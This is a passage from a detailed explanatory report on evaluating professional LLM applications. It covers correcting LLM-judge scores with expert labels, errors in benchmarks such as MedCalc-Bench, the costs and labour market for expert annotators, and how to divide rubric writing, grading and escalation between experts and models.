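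A developer can also avoid the limit by using a strong judge to evaluate a cheap, weaker application. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helps somewhat, but Dorner and colleagues show that the factor of two still holds when the judge is no better than the application. Labelling a larger share of some kinds of answers than of others could also help, though in their tests using the judge still rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

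The same limit applies to crowd workers. If their majority verdict is less accurate than the application, adding their labels can at most double the value of the expert labels. This limit applies only to estimating a pass rate, so a judge that adds little to the estimate can still be useful for finding individual bad answers.

### Reporting a corrected score

For the first application, a developer could report a pass rate of 89.9%, with a 95% interval of 86.4% to 93.4%, based on 200 random expert labels and about 10,000 judge verdicts. Few evaluations report this much detail. According to a review that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 papers on benchmarks reported any statistics.

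Arawjo recommends correcting the scores even when agreement looks high, using at least 30 human labels for each application. The report should give the judge's exact version and prompt, how the labelled answers were chosen, and how many expert labels the combined data are worth. As a rule of thumb, ρ² should be at least .4, which corresponds to a kappa of about .6 and makes each label worth about one and a half labels. Below .2, the judge isn't worth using. The judge in the example has a ρ² of .29 on the first application but only .10 on the second, where the errors are persuasive.

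Even a good ratio can mean a small saving. At a ρ² of .4, 30 expert labels combined with 300 judge verdicts give about the same precision as 47 expert labels alone, which saves 17 labels. If a physician can produce those 17 in two hours, building and checking the judge may well cost more than the physician's time.

To compare applications, Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each one, with intervals. If J clearly differs between two applications, they can't share one set of error rates. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe, because in the mathematics test the shared correction failed even though the difference in J could have been due to chance. When J is low, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the estimator that gives the best result.

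Other recent methods deal with more specific problems. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses release decisions, where a developer must use an imperfect judge to show that the failure rate is below a safety threshold. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output. That would suit a medical judge that is reliable on doses but not on emergencies. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, and offers a way to rank models when people use previous comparisons to choose the next pair.

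### When the expert labels are wrong

All these corrections treat the expert labels as the truth. Prediction-powered inference estimates the pass rate the experts would have found if they had labelled every answer, so the estimate reflects any mistakes they would have made. The formula for the judge's bias therefore applies to experts too.

Suppose the experts accept every good answer but miss three of every ten bad ones. The first application's corrected pass rate will then be close to 93% instead of 90%. If the second application's errors are persuasive enough for the experts to miss six in ten, its corrected rate will be about 94% instead of 85%. The ranking is wrong again even though the correction looks rigorous, and more labels from the same experts wouldn't fix it. Missing that many errors is realistic, since the first readers in Cecil and Freedman's study found only about a fifth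 of the errors there. It is therefore often better to have experts check 200 labels carefully than to collect 400 hasty ones.

Wrong labels can persist for years in a public benchmark. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. GPT-4 had extracted the values from each note, and a script had used them to calculate the reference answer. In one case, GPT-4 appeared to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, the script counted one part of a coma score twice. Some questions had no valid answer, such as one that applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

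Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers five times, using only the note, web search and a code tool. They kept the 887 results on which the runs largely agreed. At least 27% of the benchmark's answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most disputed cases, with one physician per case. Their answers matched the original label in 10 cases and the recalculated one in 37.

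Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original answers, 16 to 23 points lower than with the recalculated ones. The gap varied between models by about as much as the original scores did, so the wrong answers may also have distorted the ranking. A small model trained on the recalculated answers also matched the physicians more often, on 52% of the 50 disputed cases, compared with 38% for an identical model trained on the original answers.

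The physicians' figures don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because Ye and colleagues chose the cases with the largest disagreements. Gemini's answers remain the standard for most of the 887 questions, so the other models may score higher partly because they make the same mistakes as Gemini. But the recalculated answers matched the physicians' almost four times as often as the originals did, so shared mistakes probably don't explain most of the difference.

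Errors in the official answers do less harm to a ranking if they affect all models about equally. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 checked the official answers to 612 medical multiple-choice questions. Whenever Claude objected, a second reviewer defended the official answer. Of 136 objections, 125 stood. Removing those questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points but changed the order of only two, which had been tied.

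Some of that rise came from the audit's design, which concentrated on questions that models had got wrong. No physician took part, so the audit can't show that all 125 official answers were bad, but it does show how models can help find suspect answers. On 94 of the questions that no model had answered correctly, at least eight of the twelve models had chosen the same "wrong" option. The objection to the official answer stood in 59 of these cases but not in the other 35, so automatically replacing the official answer with the models' most common choice would have introduced new errors.

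Corrections also don't reach every copy of a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that developers rarely revisit labels after release and that later benchmarks copy them, errors included. The study also tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. One leading reward model's judgments matched 78% of the labels the study identified as probably wrong, while those of comparable models matched 38%. The leading model may have seen the benchmark in training, in which case its score partly measures how well it learned the errors.

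## The cost and supply of expert annotators

Even with the best statistical correction, a developer needs a few hundred careful expert labels for each application, and somebody has to pay for them. One round of grading costs

answers × experts per answer × hours per answer × hourly pay

If three physicians each grade the same 500 answers from a medical application and spend 10 minutes on each answer, the work takes 250 hours and costs $37,500 at $150 an hour. Grading four new versions a year this way costs $150,000.

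This budget leaves out several items. If the physicians disagree on a fifth of the answers and a senior colleague spends 10 minutes on each of those, adjudication adds about 17 hours, or $2,500. Four hours of calibration for each physician adds $1,800, and a recruiting firm will also charge a fee. Experts may take longer than planned. A finance professional estimated that the spreadsheet tasks in FrontierFinance would take 12.5 hours each, but Krumdick and colleagues found that analysts needed 18.3 hours on average. The same overrun would raise the cost of the physicians' round to about $55,000.

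An LLM judge can grade the same answers for a few dollars. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, paid $28.70 for 30,780 verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, grading the 500 answers once on ten criteria each would cost about $5. Long outputs cost more to grade. *DRBench Pro* (2026), which tests AI agents on long research reports, spent an average of 27 cents per report on its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that price, grading 500 reports would cost $137, which is still less than a physician charges for an hour.

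### Hours per item

Ten minutes may be enough for a short answer about a symptom, but much expert work takes longer. For *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 39 Chinese legal experts turned real cases into 850 questions with reference answers and rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians wrote and validated rubrics for individual patient encounters. The 51 lawyers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) only judged finished answers.

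| Expert work | Time per item | Cost at $150 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Score or compare legal answers (*JudgmentBench*) | about 5 minutes | $12 |
| Write a rubric for one patient encounter (*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*) | 18 minutes | $44 |
| Write a Japanese health case and review it twice (*JHealthBench-L*) | 1 hour (planned) | $150 |
| Grade a financial spreadsheet task (Krumdick and colleagues) | over 2.5 hours | over $375 |
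| Write a legal question, reference answer and rubric (Shi and colleagues) | about 3 hours | $450 |

If three experts each graded 500 tasks that took as long to grade as the spreadsheet tasks, the round would take 3,750 hours and cost over $560,000. Even the ten tasks that people graded took more than 50 hours, because each had two or three graders.

PLawBench took about 2,550 hours, at three hours per question. Shi and colleagues put its labour cost at more than 100 yuan (roughly $14) per question. If that amount covered all three hours, the rate would be less than $5 an hour, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

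Published costs are often estimates of what the work was worth, and the makers may have paid much less. An early example is CUAD, a dataset that marks 41 kinds of clause in 510 contracts. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) valued the work at over $2 million, assuming four reviews of each of 9,283 pages, at 5 to 10 minutes per review and $500 an hour. Those assumptions give a range of $1.5 million to $3.1 million.

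But $500 an hour was at the low end of what large American law firms charged clients, and law students did the labelling, with experienced lawyers checking it. At $50 an hour, the same 3,100 to 6,200 hours would have cost between $155,000 and $309,000, excluding the 70 to 100 hours of training each student received. The $2 million figure doesn't show what the Atticus Project, the non-profit behind the dataset, actually spent.

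The JudgmentBench estimate depends just as much on the assumed rate. JudgmentBench values 242 hours of lawyers' time at $48,500, counting law-firm time at $1,000 an hour and hired annotators' time at $125. These figures imply that law firms supplied about 21 of the hours, which is 9% of the time but 43% of the value.

The graders in FrontierFinance were the researchers' colleagues, who did the grading as part of the research and were not paid for it. The professionals who built the human spreadsheets were unpaid volunteers. A developer without such colleagues would have to hire people, so the researchers' spending is a poor guide to what a commercial evaluation would cost.

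### What experts earn

AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* tracks the public job boards of firms that recruit people for AI work. Median advertised pay for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ranged across firms from $24 an hour at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI between 7 November and 4 December 2026. At those rates, the physicians' round would cost $6,000 or $75,000.

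Each figure is the median of one firm's listings, so single offers can be higher or lower. Medians for each field, apparently wherever the firms hire, also vary widely:

| Field | Lowest firm median | Highest firm median | Firms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |

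A gap this large probably reflects differences in the work and the annotators as well as the employers. "Medicine and nursing" could cover both a nursing graduate who checks transcripts and a cardiologist who writes rubrics.

Civil rights attorneys can get up to $400 an hour for training AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) describes a listing that offers experienced financial advisers and holders of professional finance qualifications $90 to $150 an hour to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk appetite and plans retirement withdrawals. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more.

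Scarce specialists cost even more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. At $500 an hour, 200 labels cost about $8,300 if each takes five minutes, as the paper assumes in a worked example.

Chinese legal benchmarks have reported much lower rates. *DLawBench* (2026), which uses Chinese and English legal materials, paid roughly $40 to $60 an hour for validation by legal experts and $25 to $40 for other annotation. *LexPilot* (2026), a test of consultations on Chinese civil cases, paid two experts with master's degrees in law $15 an hour. At that rate, 250 hours would cost $3,750. But a developer can't move the work to wherever lawyers are cheapest, because an expert in Chinese divorce law isn't qualified to grade advice to a tenant in New York.

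### The firms that recruit experts

A developer without physicians or lawyers on staff can hire them through an intermediary. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which find professionals for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The intermediaries' workers include people who have lost corporate jobs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other work.

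According to 凤凰网's feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched foreign engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals who could produce training data, so it changed its business, and by 2025 it was valued at $10 billion.

The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $930 each per week. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives Mercor's average pay as $110 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor works eight or nine hours a week.

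Together that makes about 36,000 paid hours a day, and a 250-hour evaluation would take less than 1% of one day's total. The market has enough contractors in general, but many have no training in law, medicine or finance.

Most of the demand for expert annotators comes from model training. Developers can train a model to program by running its code and rewarding what works, but no such check exists for a financial analysis. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网. For one project, several hundred people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of criteria. Evaluations need the same materials, and the same people can write them.

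The developer of a legal or medical application must therefore compete with AI companies for experts' time. An AI company can use a rubric to improve a model with millions of users, so it can justify paying more for one than many developers would pay for a test. It is unclear how much this competition has raised the cost of evaluation, because listings often combine evaluation with work on improving models. The finance listing, for example, covers designing, testing and refining AI systems.

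The competition may also draw new people in. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, and that "data annotator" ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs. But projects can end without warning. A contractor whom 凤凰网 calls Katya lost her first one within days of starting. A developer who wants the same lawyers to grade the next version in six months can't assume they will still be available.

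### Limits that money does not remove

Higher pay can attract more of the existing specialists, but it can't quickly create new ones. Evaluations also appear to cover the professions unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test prompts in 29 public benchmarks. By that measure, benchmarks cover 5 of 7 legal occupations and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners.

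Mercor sells expert data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. The map also leaves out benchmarks that models have largely solved and those that don't test agents, so some of the other 77 healthcare occupations may have benchmarks that it doesn't count. Even so, the healthcare figure is plausible, because a panel of general practitioners can't cover all of medicine's many specialties.

Jurisdiction and language shrink the pool of experts further. An expert grading the maternal-health chatbot that Jha and colleagues describe has to know Indian guidelines and, for some questions, read Assamese. If the developer also needs experts who have experience with a rare complication, only a handful of people may qualify. Those few may have trained together, and their agreement could then reflect one teacher's habits.

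Experts also have other jobs. The clinicians in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* worked 919 hours over five months, about nine hours a month each. At that pace, the three physicians in the budget example would need nine months for their 250 hours, and by then the developer might have replaced the version they were grading. Hiring more physicians shortens the wait but requires more calibration and, as the HealthBench verdicts suggest, brings more interpretations of each criterion.

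Some material can't go to outside annotators without careful preparation. Nagl notes that exam scripts are personal data under European law, so even sending them to a model provider requires a legal basis and a contract. Medical records and client files are even more sensitive. Mercor promises in a job listing, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, that the work won't involve confidential or proprietary information. A law firm that wants to test contract review on its clients' contracts therefore has to use its own lawyers or anonymise the contracts first. Shi and colleagues anonymised their case files, but removing names and dates can also remove facts that the right answer depends on.

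A hospital or bank may forbid outside work in its contracts, which rules out experts who would otherwise be willing to annotate. Katya had to install monitoring software on her computer, and an employer with patient records on its laptops would be unlikely to allow such software on them.

Conflicts of interest are harder to detect when the work goes through an intermediary. An analyst shouldn't grade a valuation of a company that their bank advises. An expert who has written training criteria for a model shouldn't write the test for an application built on it, because the model may have learned that expert's preferences and would then score too well. But Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training. An annotator in that position can't disclose the conflict, even if the developer asks.

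### When paid experts produce poor labels

Hiring qualified people doesn't guarantee good labels, because a licence doesn't show whether someone can apply a rubric consistently. Shi and colleagues recruited 39 people who had all passed China's national legal qualification exam, but chose only the 17 whose work followed the project's requirements most closely to lead the validation.

A developer who hires through a platform may know less about the annotators. The job in the Mercor listing pays $50 to $60 an hour for writing questions, answers and evaluation materials. It is open to postgraduate students or people with two to three years' experience in almost any field, all of whom are called "experts" in the listing. Applicants send a CV, talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes and take a short paid test. This screening may be enough for general research questions, but it would be weak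 for medical grading, where a fluent person with a false CV could pass the interview.

Other projects check annotators' backgrounds more thoroughly. Katya's contract required a background check, though this may not show whether someone has practised in a particular specialty. There is little public evidence on how often annotators invent or inflate credentials. A developer can reduce the risk by asking physicians and lawyers for their licence numbers before work begins and looking them up in the public registers that many countries keep.

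Paying per item can also encourage haste. *ProMedical* (2026) paid licensed physicians with at least five years of practice $4 per item. A physician who spends ten minutes on each item earns $24 an hour, while one who wants $150 an hour has to finish each item in 96 seconds. *ProMedical* had more than one physician assess each item independently and settled ties by a set procedure, but these steps don't catch an omission that several physicians miss because they are hurrying.

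Hourly pay removes this incentive, but deadlines and fatigue remain. For her second project, Katya got 45 minutes' notice of a Sunday-evening briefing. After losing the first job suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep. The law students who labelled contracts for CUAD, by contrast, had weeks of training and more than 100 pages of instructions.

Annotators who work quickly aren't necessarily careless, because some judgments take less time than others. The lawyers in JudgmentBench averaged about five minutes per judgment, which may be enough to choose the better of two answers but too little to apply a long rubric. The two experts in LexPilot took 15 hours each to review 800 consultations, or just over a minute per consultation if both read them all. They only had to decide whether each consultation left out facts that a lawyer would need.

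An annotator can also paste the answer into a chatbot and submit its verdict. This is especially harmful in an evaluation because it makes the LLM judge look better. Suppose the judge agrees with physicians' own verdicts on 80% of answers and with another model's verdicts on 95%. If the physicians copy that model's verdict for 30% of the answers, the measured agreement rises from 80% to 84.5% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 95%). Agreement between the physicians, the usual check on label quality, also rises if they use the same chatbot, even though the labels are worse.

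There is also little public evidence on how many paid experts rely on chatbots for their annotations. Monitoring software may detect some of this use, but not on a second device. A better test is to include answers with planted errors that common models miss, since annotators who rely on a model will tend to miss them too. This test also identifies annotators who are merely rushing.

### Where evaluations cut back

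Suppose the developer has only $5,000. At $150 an hour and 10 minutes a label, that buys 200 labels, enough to grade 200 answers once or about 67 answers three times. If experts accept 90% of the answers, the pass rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points with 200 answers and 7 points with 67. Grading each answer once therefore appears more precise, but it does not measure disagreement between experts. This helps explain why one grader per answer is so common, as in the Japanese bar-exam study.

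Other evaluations check very few outputs. DRBench Pro had its judge assess 2,304 reports, while people checked 12, one from each domain. Those 12 reports still involved 3,695 verdicts on rubric criteria, each of which needed labels from two people. Among the legal benchmarks that Nagl reviews, one based on the Brazilian bar exam compared its judge with official scores on only three scripts. All three had passed, so the comparison couldn't show whether the judge would recognise a failing one.

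Generalists often annotate in place of specialists. The ten annotators in DRBench Pro had PhD-level education, but each of the 12 domains had two independent labels, so the annotators must have covered more than two domains each on average. Some evaluations also use less expert time for writing the criteria. A Korean bar-exam benchmark in Nagl's review used a model to generate its rubrics from expert solutions, and attorneys reviewed only 27% of the rubrics.

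Once the first version is finished, updates and new questions have to be funded from the same budget. If changes in the law affected a tenth of PLawBench's questions in a year, revising them at three hours each would take 255 hours, slightly more than the physicians' entire round. Without those revisions, PLawBench could develop the same problem as the Korean fire-safety answers, because one of its rubrics awards points for citing specific articles of the Civil Code. Shi and colleagues found that several leading models cited old or repealed statutes, and they could earn points for doing so under an outdated rubric.

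## Dividing the work between experts and models

A developer who can't pay experts for every step has to decide which steps need them most. The choice depends on how well models can now draft criteria, grade answers, identify the cases they can't judge, and select answers for experts to label.

### Drafting criteria

The best evidence that models can write good rubrics comes from finance. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for research questions, such as how large a company's debt is relative to its earnings. Before anyone asks a particular question, experts write general principles for good investment research, covering what counts as evidence, how to calculate figures and how to distribute points. Models turn these principles into a bank of 200 common tasks with 1,224 criteria, and experts screen the tasks and remove unnecessary ones.

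For each new question, the system then goes through five steps:

1. A model separates the general task from details such as the company and the period, and looks for a matching task in the bank.
2. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, researches every figure that a correct answer must contain, using only sources dated no later than a set day.
3. A reviewer model from another company, Claude Opus 5, reopens the sources and recalculates the figures.
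4. Code checks the rubric against fixed rules. For example, more than half the points must go to what the question asks for, not to intermediate steps.
5. If the rubric still fails after the permitted revisions, a person steps in.

The research makes a large difference. On three finance benchmarks with expert rubrics, a model that wrote its rubric in a single call matched 33% to 46% of the experts' criteria, including the expected values, while FinAutoRubric matched 41% to 81%. Several simpler methods included most of the experts' criteria but left out the values, so a judge would have had to work out the figures itself. Without the reviews, FinAutoRubric matched 42% of the criteria on one benchmark, down from 61%.

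Three in-house analysts then compared the expert rubric with the generated one for 45 questions, without knowing which was which. Of their 135 votes, 107 went to the generated rubric and 21 to the expert one, with seven ties. The analysts agreed with one another on 67% of verdicts, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was only .03, because with 79% of votes going to the generated rubrics, chance would produce about 66% agreement. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by such lopsided verdicts, was .60.

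The analysts agreed that the generated rubrics were usually better but disagreed about the exceptions. One objected when a rubric gave points for inputs and intermediate calculations. Another wanted more such points, so that a grader could see where a calculation had gone wrong. A model can follow either preference, but someone has to choose which one it follows.

Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained errors, including one that listed revenue as falling in 2024 for two Intel divisions when both had grown. On one benchmark, the expert rubrics often required facts that the question hadn't requested. The generated rubrics won 42 of 45 votes on that benchmark, compared with 65 of 90 on the other two.

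The vote doesn't establish that the generated rubrics measure quality better, because the analysts weren't independent of the project and the two kinds of rubric used different point formats. Scores under the two kinds also differed by an average of 19 to 22 points out of 100, so a developer can't switch from one to the other and keep the same pass mark.

Other studies are less favourable. Nagl reports that generated rubrics have fallen short of expert ones in comparisons so far, and that agreement with human graders dropped when models elaborated on human rubrics. Much of the difference from FinAutoRubric's results is probably because the models in those comparisons had no reference solution, while FinAutoRubric had the experts' principles and its writer could look up the figures. In law, even a full solution doesn't determine how many points each step earns or which errors weigh most. Nagl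 therefore recommends that models mark each criterion in their drafts that goes beyond the solution, so that the examiner knows what to confirm.

Deriving criteria from the applications' own outputs is riskier. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write 14,450 criteria based on ten products' reports on 104 financial questions. They kept the 3,687 criteria on which three LLM judges agreed for all ten reports, then dropped any that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600.

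This filter makes sense for ranking products, but it removes every criterion that no product meets. In the ClinConsensus case about lung inflammation, all eleven models omitted the same diagnostic steps. The filter would have deleted the criterion that required those steps, although a physician would most want to keep it. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold" but say they mean consistent and useful for comparison, not proven correct.

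### Grading

The case for letting models grade is stronger. Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three LLM judges decide whether reports met particular criteria. Each grader gave 4,052 verdicts. The average kappa was .694 between a model and an analyst and .622 between two analysts. Both figures measure agreement between individual graders, so the comparison is fair.

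Raw agreement was 84.8% between a model and an analyst and 81.1% between two analysts. If every disagreement came from independent mistakes, an analyst would make about 11 mistakes in 100 verdicts and a model about 6. This calculation treats a mistake shared by all the graders as a correct verdict, so it can show that the models are more consistent than the analysts but not that they are right. In 38 cases, all three analysts gave one verdict and all three models gave the other, and agreement figures can't show which group was wrong.

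Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ICBCBench*, found similar results for long financial reports. Experts drafted the rubrics, GPT-5.4 refined them and at least three other experts reviewed them. The rank correlation between judges and experts was .64, the same as between two experts. But Li and colleagues had first dropped the cases where the experts' scores showed no consensus, leaving 15 questions. The result therefore applies to reports on which experts broadly agree.

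In medicine, agreement depends on what the graders are looking for. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, had six physicians grade 300 answers to real patient questions, once as a whole and once sentence by sentence. The table gives the physicians' agreement with one another, measured by a kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. The ranges reflect two ways of combining the sentence ratings:

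| Quality | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | .74 | .88 to .90 |
| Relevance | .71 | .29 to .32 |
| Mention of risks | .24 | .27 to .43 |

On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o as the judge agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On risks, agreement was low both between GPT-4o and the physicians and among the physicians themselves. Missing warnings are hard to notice, and neither way of grading helped much. A criterion that names the warning would probably help more.

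The result on correctness is weaker than it looks, because the physicians considered nearly all the models' answers correct, so a judge that accepted every answer would also have done well. Bologna and colleagues recommend using GPT-4o to supplement physicians when their time is short, not to replace them.

### Knowing when to ask an expert

Models could take over most of the grading if they reliably passed the difficult cases to an expert. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Five models answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank medical questions. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges could mark each answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide.

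| Grader | Kappa with physicians' consensus | Abstained, easiest questions | Abstained, hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | .71 | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .69 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | .62 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | .54 | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | .33 | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The top row gives the average physician's agreement with the other nine and the median abstention rates. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement was close to a physician's, but it never abstained in 19,000 verdicts. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, it contradicted their consensus on about 12% of answers without flagging any of those verdicts.

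These were mostly small, cheap models on their lowest reasoning settings, and stronger ones may abstain more appropriately. The instructions also tied abstention to missing expertise, which isn't the same as a high risk of error. Philipp and colleagues didn't test whether either group abstained on the answers it would have misgraded. Until there is evidence that a judge does this, a developer shouldn't rely on it to flag answers that need expert review.

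Disagreement within a panel of judges is a better signal, though an incomplete one. The three judges in the study by Luan and colleagues split on 616 of the 4,052 items, and the analysts also split on 60% of those. But the analysts split on 940 items in total, so the panel's disagreement flagged only 39% of them.

If judges split on 15% of criteria and each answer has ten criteria, about four in five answers will be flagged for at least one split, assuming the splits are independent. Escalation therefore has to focus on the criteria that can fail an answer by themselves, such as whether it advises taking a feverish baby to hospital.

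Nagl also proposes escalating an answer to a human for reasons that don't depend on the judge's confidence: the answer takes an unforeseen path or contradicts itself, its score is near the pass mark, or the judge quotes text that code can't find in the answer. Escalation can still leave people with most of the work. In one calculus exam that Nagl cites, humans had to grade about 70% of the items before the results were as accurate as human grading.

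### Choosing which answers experts label

Models can also help when a developer wants to check a judge with very few expert labels. Ten or twenty random answers may happen to be unusually easy or hard to grade, which makes the judge look better or worse than it is. Metric Match, the method that Unell and colleagues developed, uses other models to avoid such samples:

1. The judge and several other models score all the answers.
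2. The developer calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models over the whole set.
3. A program draws 20 random samples of the size that the developer can afford, and calculates the same agreement within each.
4. The program selects the sample whose figure comes closest to the figure for the whole set.
5. Experts label only that sample, and the judge's agreement with them is the estimate.

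Suppose the judge's correlation with the other models is .70 over 300 answers, and .52, .69 and .81 in three samples of 20. The experts would label the second sample, because its correlation is closest to the one for all 300 answers. The method works if samples that are typical of the judge's agreement with other models are also typical of its agreement with experts.

Across 15 sets of human ratings, Metric Match reached the same accuracy as random selection with an average of 32.5% fewer labels. On one medical dataset, it needed 25 labels instead of 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, that saves $1,041.67.

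A developer who uses Metric Match once may not notice a benefit. Averaged over 40 trials, its error was smaller than that of random selection in 84% of the comparisons, but in single trials its estimate was closer to the truth only 54% of the time. The advantage was largest for the smallest samples. Because the chosen sample isn't random, the developer can't reuse its labels for prediction-powered inference. Metric Match is therefore most useful for a quick check of several candidate judges before the full validation.

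Experts can also label less of each answer. Bologna and colleagues found that physicians' ratings of three sentences per answer correlated at over .8 with their ratings of six, and took about half the work. That is enough for an average score, but if one of the six sentences contains a dangerous dose, a physician who reads three at random will miss it half the time.

### If models surpass the experts

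A more radical argument is that experts can no longer serve as the standard for the judge once models surpass them. Expert labels are useful because experts are more often right than the judge. If the judge is more often right, most disagreements between them are the experts' mistakes. Checking the judge against experts then underrates it, and using expert labels to correct its scores makes them less accurate.

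Medicine now provides strong evidence for this argument. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a Microsoft AI study, published in *Science*, that compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

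If the system and a physician err independently on the hard cases, only the system would be right in 53% of them (.83 × .64) and only the physician in 6% (.17 × .36). When just one of them is right, it would be the system about nine times in ten. A generalist's own diagnosis is a poor standard for grading such a system, because a developer who used it would reject many correct answers.

The comparison doesn't cover specialists, to whom a generalist would refer many of these cases. It also tested diagnosis, which is much harder than grading an answer when the physician already knows the established diagnosis. Microsoft needed established diagnoses to measure how often its system was right.

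A highly accurate judge can also share the application's errors. If both use the same model, and it is right on 83 of 100 hard cases, the judge may accept all 17 wrong diagnoses. On the assumption above, a physician would have the right diagnosis in about six of those 17 cases, but would also disagree with 53 correct diagnoses. So the developer shouldn't simply adopt the physician's verdicts. Someone has to investigate the disagreements with further tests or a specialist's help.

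Using a judge from another model family reduces the risk of shared errors. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five judges rated their own model's answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other families did. The comparison didn't correct for general leniency, so some of these judges may rate every model's answers more favourably.

When experts hold different defensible views, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to surpass them. On the Thai question about company directors, even a model with more legal knowledge than all three examiners could not establish that a correct result stated without its legal basis deserves seven points rather than one. German courts protect candidates in a related situation. Nagl explains that an examiner may not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues for it consistently and with weighty reasons.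 Keeping only the evaluation criteria on which all judges agree tends to remove such questions, which raises the agreement figures.

Other standards exist because a profession or an institution has set them. How cautious a triage chatbot should be and which errors should fail a legal opinion, for example, are partly matters of choice. A model can predict what most physicians would decide and generate arguments for a better rule, but a rule becomes the standard only when people with the authority to adopt it do so. This is a good reason to keep experts involved, but they would have less work than they do now, because setting a rule takes far less time than grading thousands of answers against it. Patients also have a claim to help set the rule for triage, since they have a stake in how often a chatbot sends them to hospital unnecessarily.

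Accountability doesn't depend on whether the expert or the model is more accurate. German law, Nagl notes, requires examiners to read every script themselves and to reconsider their own grades if a candidate raises substantiated objections. A more accurate model would not remove either duty. These rules cover decisions about candidates, not a developer's tests of a chatbot, but someone still has to answer for releasing a chatbot that harms a child. That person must understand the evaluation and have the power to stop the release. They don't have to grade 500 answers themselves, but their approval would add little if they merely trusted the model judge.

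The argument for replacing experts is strongest where a question has an answer that someone can establish independently of the graders. For such questions, a better model should eventually do most of the grading, and the developer should spend the experts' time on disagreements and on the grading standard.

### Ground truth without annotators

Patient outcomes are the most convincing independent check in medicine because, unlike agreement with physicians, they can show whether patients who use an application do better. But they are slow to measure and noisy. Suppose 10% of patients return to hospital under the old version of an application and 8% under the new one. A randomised trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the developer might have replaced both versions by the time it ended.

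Outcomes are also weak evidence of whether a single answer was good. If a chatbot tells parents to keep a feverish six-week-old at home, the baby may well recover even though the advice was dangerous. And someone has to decide which outcomes count, for instance when a treatment extends life but makes it more painful.

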